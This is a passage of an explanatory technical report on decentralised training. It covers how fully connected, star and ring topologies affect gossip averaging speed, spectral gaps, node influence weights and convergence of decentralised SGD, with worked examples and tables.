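# How network topology affects information spread and learning quality in decentralised training

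## What is decentralised training, and what do fully connected, star and ring mean?

In decentralised training, many machines train one machine-learning model without a central machine to coordinate them. Each machine keeps its own copy of the model and its own data. In each round, it trains its copy on its data, swaps copies with a few other machines, and replaces its copy with an average of its own and those it received. Over many rounds, the copies become more similar and come to reflect all the data, even though the machines exchange only models.

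The machines are the nodes of a network. Two nodes that exchange models are neighbours and have a link between them, and the pattern of links is the topology. Links are logical, meaning they show which nodes average their models together, so the same sixteen computers on one office switch can form a ring or a star without rewiring. A node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Density is the share of all possible links that exist. The distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them, and the network's diameter is the largest distance between any two nodes.

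In ordinary large-scale training, by contrast, the machines average their gradients (the directions in which the model's parameters should change to reduce its error) across the whole group at every step. They typically use an all-reduce, an operation that leaves the exact average on every machine. Each step therefore needs communication among all copies of the model and waits for the slowest participant (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026, *SPICE*). Federated learning is more similar to decentralised training. It keeps data on the devices that collected them, but a central server sends out the model, gathers the trained versions and averages them.

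### Why anyone trains this way

One reason to decentralise training is to avoid concentrating traffic at a central server, which has to exchange a model with every node in every round. A node in a decentralised network exchanges models only with its neighbours. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, compared the two arrangements on clusters of up to 112 graphics processors. Decentralised training ran up to ten times faster than well-optimised centralised versions where the network had low bandwidth or high latency. On fast connections, all the methods ran at about the same speed.

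Training spread over several sites normally runs over slow links. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, using a method that also keeps most of its useful output when hardware fails. Other groups spread training out because no single member owns enough machines. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* describes the popular picture of thousands of small data centres or individuals pooling spare computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the largest such models from Pluralis Research, Prime Intellect and Nous Research used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes a later run, Covenant 72B, in which about 20 participants, each with eight high-end processors, trained a 72-billion-parameter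 language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of words). Anyone could join without prior approval.

The other usual arguments for decentralised training are privacy and fault tolerance. *Decentralized Learning Made Easy with DecentralizePy* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2023) lists both, along with scalability. Hospitals that are not allowed to pool patient records can still exchange models, although a model may reveal something about the records it was trained on. There is also no central server that could fail or that participants would have to trust.

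### Decentralised SGD, step by step

The basic algorithm is decentralised SGD. SGD, short for stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network: take a small random batch of data, compute the gradient on it, and move the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the error. The decentralised version adds averaging. All nodes start from the same model, and in each round every node i does the following:

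1. It draws a batch from its own data and computes the gradient gᵢ at its current model xᵢ.
2. It takes a gradient step to get yᵢ = xᵢ − η·gᵢ, where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step.
3. It sends yᵢ to its neighbours and receives their models.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own model and theirs as its new model.

In one line, which is also how Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026), in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD*, write it:

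**xᵢ(new) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ − η·gⱼ)**

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to the model of node j, and it is zero where no link exists. These weights form the mixing matrix W. Its entries lie between 0 and 1 and each row sums to one, so every node computes a weighted average. Most theory also assumes that W is symmetric (i gives j the same weight as j gives i), which makes every column sum to one as well. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic. The column condition keeps the mean of all the models fixed while averaging moves the individual models towards it.

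Simple equal-weight averaging does not always satisfy it. On a star of 16 nodes, each outer node would give half its weight to the hub, and the common value would drift towards the hub's value. A standard remedy, which Dhasade and colleagues use in their experiments, is the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Each link gets the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger of the degrees at its two ends, and each node keeps the remaining weight for its own model. On a ring every node has degree 2, so all weights are 1/3, which Lian and colleagues also use for their ring.

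A network small enough to work by hand shows the update at work. Four nodes A, B, C and D form a ring in that order, with D linked back to A. The mixing matrix is:

| | from A | from B | from C | from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **D** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Let the model be a single number that starts at 0 on every node, and let the learning rate be 0.1. The data on A give a gradient of −120, and the data on the other nodes give 0. After the gradient step, A holds 0 − 0.1 × (−120) = 12 and the others still hold 0. Each node then averages its value with its neighbours' values. A computes (12 + 0 + 0)/3 = 4. B and D each have A as a neighbour, so they also get 4. C's only neighbours are B and D, which both sent 0, so C stays at 0. Averaging has changed the four values from 12, 0, 0, 0 to 4, 4,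 0, 4, but their mean is still 3.

If no further gradients arrive, a second round of averaging gives 4 on A and about 2.67 on each of the others, and later rounds bring all four towards 3. Repeated averaging with neighbours only is called gossip averaging. The nodes' disagreement is the distance of their models from the mean of those models. In a real training run, each new gradient step pulls the copies apart again while averaging pulls them together, so the disagreement does not simply die away.

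The algorithm's averaging and gradient steps can run in either order. In Lian and colleagues' original version, each node averages first and then applies a gradient computed at its old model. This lets a node compute and communicate at the same time, so communication adds no time if it takes less time than the gradient. In the example above, A would end the round at 12, and this would affect B and D one round later. Lian and colleagues' proof that the method converges holds for both orders. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD*, agree about convergence but find the averaging-first order harder to handle in proofs about how well the trained model performs on unseen data.

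The final model is usually the mean of all the copies, which takes one global averaging step after the last round. By then the copies are so close together that any one of them can be used instead, as Lian and colleagues prove for their version.

### From distributed averaging to neural networks

Both halves of the algorithm are about forty years old. *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues, 2006) cites Tsitsiklis's MIT doctoral thesis, *Problems in decentralized decision making and computation* (1985), as one of the earliest references on distributed averaging. In a 1984 report by Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans, *Distributed Asynchronous Deterministic and Stochastic Gradient Optimization Algorithms*, each processor forms a weighted average of its own values and those it has just received, then adds a gradient-like step. The processors can run at different speeds and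 receive messages late. The 1986 version appeared in a control-theory journal, and much of the later work stayed in that field. Boyd and colleagues studied averaging by itself, using a network of thermometers as motivation. Each sensor has a noisy reading and can communicate only with nearby sensors, and the best estimate of the temperature is the mean of all readings. They related the averaging time to an eigenvalue of the mixing matrix. Their definition of gossip is narrower than the one used here, because a node may contact only one neighbour at a time. Lian and colleagues applied the method to neural networks in 2017. Until then, researchers had treated decentralised algorithms as a compromise for networks where centralised ones were not possible. Lian and colleagues' analysis was the first to identify conditions in which a decentralised algorithm could outperform a centralised one.

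### Similar data, different data and dishonest nodes

How much the topology matters depends heavily on how similar the nodes' data is. Nodes have similar data, or IID data (for "independent and identically distributed"), if they all draw from one shared collection or each receives a random share of it. If the nodes are hospitals, and one sees mostly children and another mostly the elderly, they have different data, also called non-IID or heterogeneous. Experimenters often create this difference artificially by distributing labels unevenly. For example, Dhasade and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that no node had pictures from more than four classes.

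Theorists measure how much the nodes' data differ by comparing gradients. Takezawa and colleagues take the squared distance between the gradient on all of a node's own data and the gradient on the whole network's data, then average it over the nodes. They write ζ² for an upper limit on this average. When ζ is zero, every node would move the model in the same direction if batches weren't chosen at random. Language-model training is usually close to this case. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) note in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* that the machines sample from a shared corpus, so researchers typically treat their data as similar. The data differ more when the nodes are phones or hospitals.

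Everything so far assumes that nodes follow the rules. Researchers call dishonest nodes Byzantine. A Byzantine node can send any message to any node, send different messages to different neighbours, and coordinate with other Byzantine nodes. The definition is deliberately broad, because a defence that holds against arbitrary messages also holds against broken hardware and corrupted data. Plain averaging does not protect against Byzantine nodes. If C in the four-node ring reports 300 where it should report 0, B computes (12 + 0 + 300)/3 = 104, and so does D.

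### The three topologies

In a fully connected network, every node is a neighbour of every other. In a star, one node is the hub, and every other node links only to it. In a ring, each node has two neighbours and the links form a circle. The table gives each network's measurements for n nodes, with the values for 16 nodes in brackets.

| Topology | Links | Largest degree | Diameter | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
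| Fully connected | n(n−1)/2 (120) | n−1 (15) | 1 (1) | 1 |
| Star | n−1 (15) | n−1 (15), at the hub | 2 (2) | 2/n (0.125) |
| Ring | n (16) | 2 (2) | n/2, rounded down (8) | 2/(n−1) (0.133) |

The star and the ring have almost the same density but very different structures. On the star, any two nodes are at most two links apart, but all traffic runs through the hub, and if the hub fails, the other 15 nodes have no links left. On the ring, every node has the same role and losing one leaves the other 15 connected in a line, but opposite nodes are eight links apart.

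A model crosses one link per averaging round, so the diameter is also the smallest number of rounds after which every node's data can have affected every other node's model. With 16 nodes, that is one round for the fully connected network, two for the star and eight for the ring. The diameter doesn't measure how large the effect is. How quickly the copies of the model come close to agreement depends on the eigenvalues of the mixing matrix.

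Many networks used in practice fall between these types. Lian and colleagues gave each machine in a 16-machine ring a third link, to the machine farthest from it, and found that this improved convergence. This adds only eight links to the ring's 16 and cuts the diameter from eight to four.

### Words with more than one meaning

Papers use all of these names for arrangements that behave quite differently, and comparing their results without noticing this leads to errors.

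"Star" most often refers to federated learning. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Joint Resource Allocation Strategies in Federated Edge Learning* (2024), it means every device connects directly to a central server, which combines the models and distributes the result. The server waits for all the models before it sends the result back, so every device ends the round with the exact mean. If A starts at 12 and the other three devices at 0, all four hold 3 after one round, as they would in a fully connected network with equal weights.

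The result is different on a star where every node runs decentralised SGD. Let B be the hub, an ordinary node that averages by the same rule as the rest. The Metropolis–Hastings weight on each link is 1/4, so after one round B holds 3, A still holds 9, and C and D hold 0. The outer nodes' models reach one another only in later rounds. *Performance Analysis of Decentralized Federated Learning Deployments* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses "star" in a third sense. Its central device trains on its own data, as a node does, but also aggregates the models for all the others, as a server does. It is clearer to use "server star" for any arrangement in which the centre averages for everyone, and "star" for a network whose hub is an ordinary node.

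"Ring" has three meanings. In decentralised SGD, it means the network in the worked example, where each node averages its model with those of its two neighbours. Jiang and colleagues call this an "aggregate" ring and distinguish it from a "continuous" ring, in which devices take turns training the model and don't average. A trains the model and passes it to B, B trains it further and passes it to C, and so on round the ring.

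The third meaning is ring all-reduce, which computes an exact average over a circle of machines. Each of the n machines cuts its model (or gradient) into n pieces. In the first phase, the pieces travel round the circle and each machine adds its own values to what it receives, until every machine holds the finished sum of one piece. In the second phase, the finished pieces travel round until every machine has all of them. With 16 machines, each one sends 1.875 times the size of the model, according to Cagnasso and colleagues in *SPICE*. Although messages move only between neighbours, every machine finishes with the same exact mean, so for learning, ring all-reduce is equivalent to a fully connected network. Findings about slow mixing on rings do not apply to it. Surveys do not always distinguish ring all-reduce from training on a ring network. *Topology-aware Federated Learning in Edge Computing*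 (2023), for example, uses the heading "ring topology" for both a framework inspired by ring all-reduce and Basil, a Byzantine-resistant training method that arranges nodes in a logical ring.

"Mesh" often means fully connected, as in *Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023), where each client sends its model to all the others. Elsewhere it can mean any network in which devices have several direct links.

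Even the term "decentralised" can mislead, because machines that are far apart may still compute a global average. DiLoCo, a widely used method for training language models across sites, lets each site train alone for many steps and then averages all the copies with an all-reduce. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, by Cagnasso and colleagues, shows that its gossip method becomes DiLoCo exactly when the network is fully connected. Decoupled DiLoCo, the variant that Google DeepMind ran across four regions, has a central synchroniser, so it is a server star.

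## How fast does information spread on each topology?

On the 16-node ring, a model needs eight rounds to reach the opposite side, and it arrives heavily diluted because every node on the way mixes it with other models. Theorists usually measure how fast information spreads by leaving out the gradient steps. They give the nodes different starting values, apply only gossip averaging, and count the rounds until the disagreement falls to a chosen fraction of its initial size. Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat (2017), in *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization*, call this count the convergence time. The calculation needs only one number per node, because averaging treats each model parameter separately and with the same weights.

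### Why disagreement shrinks by a fixed factor

In the four-node ring of the earlier example, the values went from 12, 0, 0, 0 to 4, 4, 0, 4 and then to 4, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67, with a mean of 3 throughout. Disagreement here is the square root of the summed squared distances from the mean. It starts at 10.39 and falls by a factor of three each round, to 3.46 and then 1.15.

This factor is an eigenvalue of the mixing matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the nodes that one round of averaging multiplies by a single number, its eigenvalue. The pattern in which all nodes hold the same value has eigenvalue 1, since averaging equal values changes nothing. If the network is connected and every node keeps some weight for its own model, all other eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1, so the other patterns fade. If an eigenvalue is negative, the pattern's highs and lows swap places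 each round as it fades.

A symmetric matrix for n nodes has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and any set of starting values is a sum of them. The all-equal part of that sum is the mean, and the other parts make up the disagreement. After t rounds, a pattern with eigenvalue λₖ has shrunk to λₖᵗ times its original size. Because the patterns are at right angles, their squared sizes add up as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the total shrinks at least as fast as the slowest pattern. With λ for the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, this gives:

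**disagreement after t rounds ≤ λᵗ × disagreement at the start**

In the four-node ring, the eigenvalues other than 1 are 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3. They all have the same absolute value, so the disagreement fell by exactly the same factor each time. Takezawa and colleagues show that the bound is tight, because the two sides are equal if the nodes start in the slowest pattern. Nedić and colleagues state the bound with singular values, which lets them cover weights that change from round to round. For a fixed symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

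The spectral gap is 1 − λ, and a larger gap means faster mixing. To cut the disagreement to 1%, the nodes need at most ln(100)/ln(1/λ) rounds, rounded up. When the gap is small, that is close to 4.6 divided by the gap. Some papers, such as the one by Takezawa and colleagues, square the eigenvalue first and define the gap as 1 − λ², which is about twice as large when λ is near 1.

### Eigenvalues of the three topologies

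The weights in this part follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule: 1/(1 + the larger degree) for each link.

In a **fully connected** network, every node has degree n − 1, so each link has weight 1/n, and each node also gives its own value weight 1/n. Every node therefore has the exact mean after one round, and every eigenvalue other than 1 is zero.

**Star.** The hub has degree n − 1, so every link again gets weight 1/n. The hub's own value also gets weight 1/n, so after one round the hub holds the exact mean of all n values. It stays there because doubly stochastic weights never change the mean. An outer node puts weight 1/n on the hub's value and 1 − 1/n on its own, so from the second round on it moves only 1/n of the remaining distance towards the mean each time. The second-largest eigenvalue is therefore 1 − 1/n. It belongs to the patterns in which the outer nodes differ among themselves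 and the hub is at the mean. The remaining pattern, with the hub on one side of the mean and all the outer nodes together on the other, has eigenvalue zero.

Information on a star spreads much faster from the hub than from an outer node. If the hub of a 16-node star starts with the value 16 and the other nodes start with 0, every node holds 1 after one round. If an outer node starts with 16 instead, after one round that node still holds 15, the hub holds 1, and the other 14 nodes hold 0.

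**Ring.** Each node gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. The eigenvectors are waves around the circle. If node j holds cos(θj), where θ = 2πk/n and k is the number of complete waves, its neighbours hold cos(θ(j−1)) and cos(θ(j+1)), which add up to 2cos(θ)·cos(θj). Averaging therefore multiplies each value by (1 + 2cos θ)/3. The slowest wave to shrink is the longest, with k = 1, where half of the ring is above the mean and half is below. Most nodes then have neighbours with values close to their own, so averaging changes little. Setting k = 1 gives λ = (1 + 2cos(2π/n))/3 for rings of four or more nodes. The other eigenvalues lie between −1/3 and 1, as *An Improved Analysis of Gradient Tracking for Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022) also finds for this ring.

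The round counts in the next table were calculated for this report from these formulas and are not published measurements. Each count is the number of rounds guaranteed to reduce disagreement to 1% of its initial level, whatever the starting values.

| Topology | λ for n nodes | Spectral gap, 16 nodes | Rounds, 16 nodes | Rounds, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
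| Star | 1 − 1/n | 0.0625 | 72 | about 293 |
| Ring | (1 + 2cos(2π/n))/3 | 0.0507 | 89 | about 1,430 |

With 16 nodes, the star and the ring need similar numbers of rounds. The difference increases as the network grows, because the star's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the ring's in proportion to 1/n² (about 13.2/n² on a large ring). Quadrupling the number of nodes multiplies the rounds needed by about four on the star and sixteen on the ring. In small networks, the ring is faster. With 12 nodes it needs 50 rounds and the star 53, at 13 nodes they are nearly equal, and beyond that the star is faster. Diameter would not predict the ring's lead at 12 nodes, since the ring's diameter is 6 and a star's is 2 at any size.

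*DOFFO_TR* (2026), which proposes a decentralised optimisation method, also notes that a ring needs little communication per round, because each node sends only two messages, but spreads information slowly. A few extra links can help a great deal. Lian and colleagues' 16-machine ring, in which each machine has a third link to the one farthest away, has λ = 0.854 with Metropolis–Hastings weights and needs 30 rounds instead of the plain ring's 89. The third link quickly removes the long wave because opposite nodes hold opposite values in it. The slowest pattern to disappear is now two waves around the circle, in which opposite nodes hold equal values and the extra links have no effect.

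The table shows worst cases. If only one node of the 16-node ring starts out different from the rest, the disagreement is spread over waves of all lengths, and most of them fade within a few rounds. The disagreement then falls to 1% after 70 rounds. On the star, if a single outer node differs, this still takes the full 72 rounds. The speed therefore depends on all the eigenvalues, not just the gap, and this dependence also matters in the analysis of training.

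Nodes can also speed up averaging by storing their previous values. Nedić and colleagues describe a method in which each node averages and then moves a little further in the direction its value has just changed. If the nodes have a rough estimate of n, the number of nodes, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to n on any connected network, whereas plain averaging on a ring takes a number of rounds that grows with n². The bound has large constants, so for 16 nodes it guarantees 1% only after about 1,400 rounds, and it falls below the number of rounds for plain averaging on a ring only at about 250 nodes.

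### Why the weights matter as much as the links

The star takes 72 rounds because of its weights. Nedić and colleagues explain that the hub's high degree makes the Metropolis weights on its links very small, so each round changes the outer nodes very little and the hub becomes a bottleneck.

In the simplest alternative, each node averages its own value and its neighbours' values with equal weights. On the ring and the fully connected network, where all nodes have the same degree, this gives the same weights as before. On the star, each outer node now gives the hub's value a weight of 1/2 instead of 1/16. The differences among outer nodes halve in every round, so λ is 1/2 and about 7 rounds are enough. This doesn't depend on the size of the star, so a star with 64 nodes also needs about 7 rounds.

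But the nodes no longer settle on the mean. If the hub of the 16-node star starts at 16 and the others at 0, the mean is 1. After one round the hub holds 1 and each outer node holds 8. After two rounds the hub holds 7.56 and each outer node holds 4.5, and all of them eventually settle at about 5.57. If one outer node had started at 16 instead of the hub, they would all have settled at about 0.70.

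A node's influence weight is its share in the final value. For plain neighbourhood averaging, this weight follows from a quantity that stays the same in every round. Let node i have degree dᵢ and value xᵢ. Its new value is the sum of its own and its neighbours' values, divided by dᵢ + 1. Multiplying the new value by dᵢ + 1 gives back that sum. When we add these sums over the whole network, each old value xⱼ appears dⱼ + 1 times, once for node j and once for each of its neighbours. The total of (dᵢ + 1)·xᵢ over all nodes is therefore the same before and after the round.

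Once all nodes hold a common value c, this total equals c times the sum of all the (dᵢ + 1). In a network with N nodes and E links, that sum is 2E + N, because each link adds one to the degrees of two nodes. Dividing by it gives c as a weighted average of the starting values, in which node i has the weight:

**influence weight of node i = (dᵢ + 1)/(2E + N)**

In *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) obtain the same formula from the mixing matrix's left eigenvector for eigenvalue 1. They separate two effects of topology that the usual analysis merges. That eigenvector determines how much each node's information counts, and the remaining eigenvalues determine how fast the nodes agree. With doubly stochastic weights, every node has influence 1/N, so topology affects only the speed.

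The 16-node star has 15 links, so 2E + N is 46. The hub's influence weight is 16/46 (about 35%), eight times each outer node's weight of 2/46 (about 4%). As the star grows, the hub's weight falls towards one third, while an equal share (1/N) falls towards zero. At 64 nodes the hub still has about 34%, more than twenty times an equal share. The hub's large weight matters most when its data are unusual or it is dishonest.

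Less extreme networks show the effect too. In one 30-node network from Palmieri and colleagues, the best-connected node had 18 neighbours and an influence weight of 0.134, while a node with two neighbours had a weight of 0.021. An equal share would have been 0.033. In networks with randomly placed links, the weights become nearly equal once the average degree is much larger than the logarithm of the number of nodes.

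### Speed against equal influence on the star

On a large star, no choice of non-negative averaging weights can both spread information quickly and give every node equal influence. Equal influence requires each column of the mixing matrix to sum to one, so the weights that the outer nodes give the hub can add up to at most one. With 15 outer nodes, their average weight on the hub is at most 1/15, so they cannot all move quickly towards the hub's value. With equal influence, this star needs at least 67 rounds, compared with 72 for Metropolis weights. Nedić and colleagues note that weights optimised for a particular network can be faster than Metropolis weights, though finding them requires solving a network-wide problem. On the star, optimised non-negative weights still leave most of the delay.

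Information can spread faster on a star only if the hub gains influence. If the hub's influence weight is h, each outer node can give it a weight of at most h/(1 − h). The next table applies this limit to the 16-node star, and we again calculated the figures ourselves. When nodes have unequal influence, disagreement is their distance from the influence-weighted average, with each node's squared distance weighted by its influence.

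| Weights on the 16-node star | Weight an outer node gives the hub | Hub's influence | Rounds to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy Metropolis | 1/30 | 6.25% | 136 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 1/16 | 6.25% | 72 |
| Fastest with equal influence | 1/15 | 6.25% | 67 |
| Fastest with hub at 10% | 1/9 | 10% | 40 |
| Fastest with hub at 20% | 1/4 | 20% | 17 |
| Plain neighbourhood average | 1/2 | about 35% | 7 |

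Nedić and colleagues compare networks using the lazy Metropolis rule, which gives each link a weight of one over twice the larger degree of the two nodes it connects. The halving prevents values from oscillating forever, which can happen under the ordinary Metropolis rule without the "one plus" in its denominator. On a ring with an even number of nodes, that rule would give 1/2 to each neighbour and nothing to the node itself, so alternating high and low values would swap places at every step.

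These differences in weights help explain why published rankings of the star conflict. Nedić and colleagues give an upper bound for the star that grows with n², the same as for a chain of nodes. The exact eigenvalue under their weights is 1 − 1/(2(n − 1)), so the number of rounds grows in proportion to n, and their bound is correct but loose. Wang and colleagues put the star in the fastest class with the fully connected network, where the gap doesn't shrink as nodes join. That cannot hold for the doubly stochastic matrices they assume, because the hub's column must sum to 1, which forces the gap down to 1/(n − 1) or less. It does hold for plain neighbourhood averaging, where the gap is 1/2.

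Unequal influence is sometimes desirable, for instance when one node holds much more data than the others. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build weights that give every node a prescribed influence. The rule extends Metropolis–Hastings, and a node needs to know only its neighbours' degrees and prescribed influence. The paper compares this method with one that keeps influence equal in the averaging and instead multiplies each node's loss (the error that training reduces) by its prescribed weight. Both methods aim at the same final model. On networks of 16 and 32 nodes that trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, building the influence into the averaging gave a consistently lower training loss, in some cases even with a smaller spectral gap. The runs used gradient tracking, a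 variant of decentralised SGD in which nodes also exchange estimates of the overall gradient, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to the basic algorithm.

Liu and colleagues also recommend giving each node a degree proportional to its prescribed influence. A star suits a task in which one node should dominate, but a network with equal degrees is better when all nodes should count equally.

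### Why a server star avoids the problem

A server star avoids the conflict between speed and equal influence because its two hops happen in sequence. The nodes send their models to the centre, which then sends back the exact mean to replace them. In a network of 16, each node's data therefore have a weight of 1/16.

In decentralised SGD, the hub sends out its old model while it collects the others, so the outer nodes never receive the new average in the same round. They also keep part of their own models when they average.

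### From averaging to training

During training, the disagreement levels off instead of vanishing, and Palmieri and colleagues bound the level. Suppose that the nodes' gradients never differ from their influence-weighted mean by more than G, measured across the whole network, and that η is the learning rate. Then the disagreement just after averaging eventually stays at or below:

**η · G · λ/(1 − λ)**

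For 16 nodes, this limit is zero on the fully connected network, 15ηG on the Metropolis–Hastings star and about 18.7ηG on the ring. On the star with plain averaging, it is only ηG, but this is disagreement around a common model that gives more weight to the hub's data. Actual disagreement can be much lower than these limits, especially when the nodes have similar data and their gradients are therefore nearly the same. The limits also don't measure how much disagreement harms accuracy.

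*Federated Learning for Distributed Spectrum Sensing in NextG Communication Networks* (Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek, 2022) shows how difficult it is to separate these effects in practice. In its simulation, wireless sensors learned to tell one type of radio signal from another. Each sensor received the signals under conditions that depended on its location, trained a small neural network on them and averaged this model with its neighbours' models, without a server. The researchers tested every sensor's model on data from all the sensors in its network and recorded the best average accuracy. They counted a network as converged once this figure had not risen noticeably for 100 rounds.

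| Network | Sensors | Best average accuracy | Rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 6 | 82.4% | 794 |
| Line | 5 | 91.0% | 900 |
| Random | 20 | 92.2% | 704 |
| Ring | 12 | 93.6% | 580 |
| Grid | 16 | 93.9% | 581 |

The star came last by almost nine percentage points. Shi and colleagues call this counterintuitive because the star looks like the standard arrangement of federated learning. They attribute the result to the lack of a server, because the central sensor averages all the models but the other sensors do not adopt that average as their own model.

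Slow mixing is unlikely to be the main cause of the star's lower accuracy. A six-node star cuts disagreement to 1% in 7 rounds with plain averaging and in 26 with Metropolis–Hastings weights, while the 12-node ring needs 50 rounds and still reached a much higher accuracy. Losing half of all messages also did not reduce accuracy in the random network, which reached 93.0% with the losses and 92.2% without them. The hub's influence could have contributed, since plain averaging gives the hub 37.5% of the total influence in a six-node star. But the networks also differed in the number and positions of their sensors, and therefore in the data they had to learn from. The experiment shows that a star without a server can do badly, but not how much of the star's deficit came from its topology.

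## Does topology change accuracy when all nodes hold similar data?

When all nodes hold similar data, a ring usually trains a model about as well as a fully connected network in the same number of rounds. Researchers have seen this since they first applied decentralised SGD to neural networks. In 2017, Lian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with up to a hundred machines, and their training curves almost overlapped. Two years later, Luo and colleagues found no significant difference in convergence per round "even when spectral gaps are very dissimilar". The theory of the time predicted a large difference, and a proof removed much of this mismatch only in 2026. The same proof helps to explain why the star is an exception.

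### The standard bound

Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*, proved the bound that later work starts from. It limits how large the gradient of the overall loss can still be after R rounds, measured at the mean of all the nodes' models. A small gradient means that training has little left to gain nearby. For neural networks, and up to constant factors, Takezawa and colleagues restate it as:

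**average squared gradient ≤ √(L·σ²·F₀/(n·R)) + [(σ²/p + ζ²/p²)·(1 − p)·L²·F₀²/R²]^(1/3) + L·F₀/(R·p)**

Here n is the number of nodes, and F₀ is how far the starting loss is above its minimum. L measures how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters move. The gradient noise σ² is the expected squared error from computing a gradient on a small random batch. The topology enters through p = 1 − λ², which is the spectral gap 1 − λ with λ squared. The data-difference term ζ² is zero when all nodes draw from the same data.

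The three parts of the sum have different causes:

- **Shared noise**, √(L·σ²·F₀/(n·R)), is what remains of the gradient noise after averaging over n nodes. Centralised training has the same term, and it does not contain p.
- **Disagreement**, the part in square brackets, arises because each node computes its gradient at its own model and not at the mean model.
- **Learning rate**, L·F₀/(R·p), arises because the proof only works for learning rates below roughly p/L.

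With similar data, the disagreement part depends on the network through (1 − p)/p, which equals λ²/(1 − λ²). For 16 nodes with Metropolis–Hastings weights, this ratio is 0 on the fully connected network, 7.3 on the star and 9.1 on the ring.

Under this bound, the effect of topology eventually becomes negligible. Shared noise falls as 1/√R, more slowly than the other two parts, so it dominates the bound after enough rounds. Researchers call the number of rounds this takes the transient time. On a ring, the bound gives a transient time proportional to n⁷, so doubling the number of nodes multiplies it by 128.

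Koloskova and colleagues tested the prediction on a simple least-squares problem with 25 nodes, tuning the learning rate separately for each case. The ring, the torus (a grid whose opposite edges connect) and the fully connected network needed about the same number of rounds when gradient noise was high, but topology made a clear difference when there was little noise. However, a transient time of n⁷ cannot explain why the curves for different topologies overlap from the first rounds in some experiments.

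### Gradient differences matter, not gradient size

*Decentralized gradient methods* (Neglia, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why earlier bounds exaggerated the effect of topology. The bounds used the full size of the gradients, although only the differences between nodes cause disagreement. If every node computes the same gradient, the models stay identical on any network, however large that gradient is. The bounds also assumed that all the differences fall into the pattern that fades most slowly, such as the long wave around a ring. When the data are divided at random, the differences spread over all the patterns, most of which fade quickly.

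With randomly divided data, these corrections tightened an older bound by a factor of between 3 and 63, depending on the task and batch size. Neglia and colleagues then used both bounds to predict when the ring's training loss would visibly separate from that of the fully connected network. They counted the curves as separate once the gap between them reached 4% of the total fall in loss during training. These are three of their results with 16 machines:

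| Task | Batch size | Older bound | New bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 500 | round 1 | round 22 | round 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | round 1 | round 10 | round 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | round 1 | round 21 | not within 1,040 rounds |

The gap did not reach 10% in any of the runs with randomly divided data. The new bound was closer to the measurements, but it still predicted separation too early. It also assumes a convex loss (one with a single valley), which neural networks do not have. Takezawa and colleagues add that it requires a limit on gradient size and does not improve on the standard bound.

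### Linked nodes can use larger learning rates

Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (2022), in *Beyond spectral gap*, objected to a different part of the theory. The standard proof requires smaller learning rates on sparser networks, even smaller than a node could use alone. In practice, people link nodes so that they can use larger learning rates, because averaging reduces the gradient noise that often limits them.

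They show this on a toy problem that they can solve exactly. Each node tries to bring all its parameters to zero, using gradients that are right on average but very noisy. The squared distance from the solution shrinks in each round by the fraction:

**r = 1 − (1 − η)² − (s − 1)·η²/m**

In this formula, η is the learning rate, s is the noise level (the number of parameters plus two), and m is the number of nodes over which the noise averages out. The value of m is 1 for a node training alone and n in a fully connected network.

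With 50 parameters, s is 52. We calculated the following figures from the formula ourselves. A single node does best with a learning rate of 0.019, and its squared error falls by 1.9% per round. Sixteen fully connected nodes can use a learning rate of 0.24, and the error falls by 24% per round. On a 16-node ring, m is about 8, the best learning rate is about 0.09, and the error falls by 12% per round. This is about half the fully connected network's rate and six times the single node's.

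Vogels and colleagues call m the effective number of neighbours. They define it through a process that imitates training. Each node holds a number, and in every round it shrinks that number slightly, adds fresh random noise and averages with its neighbours. The effective number of neighbours is how many times smaller the variance becomes because of the averaging. For a symmetric mixing matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ it is:

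**m = [1/(1 − γ)] / [(1/n) · Σ λᵢ²/(1 − γ·λᵢ²)]**

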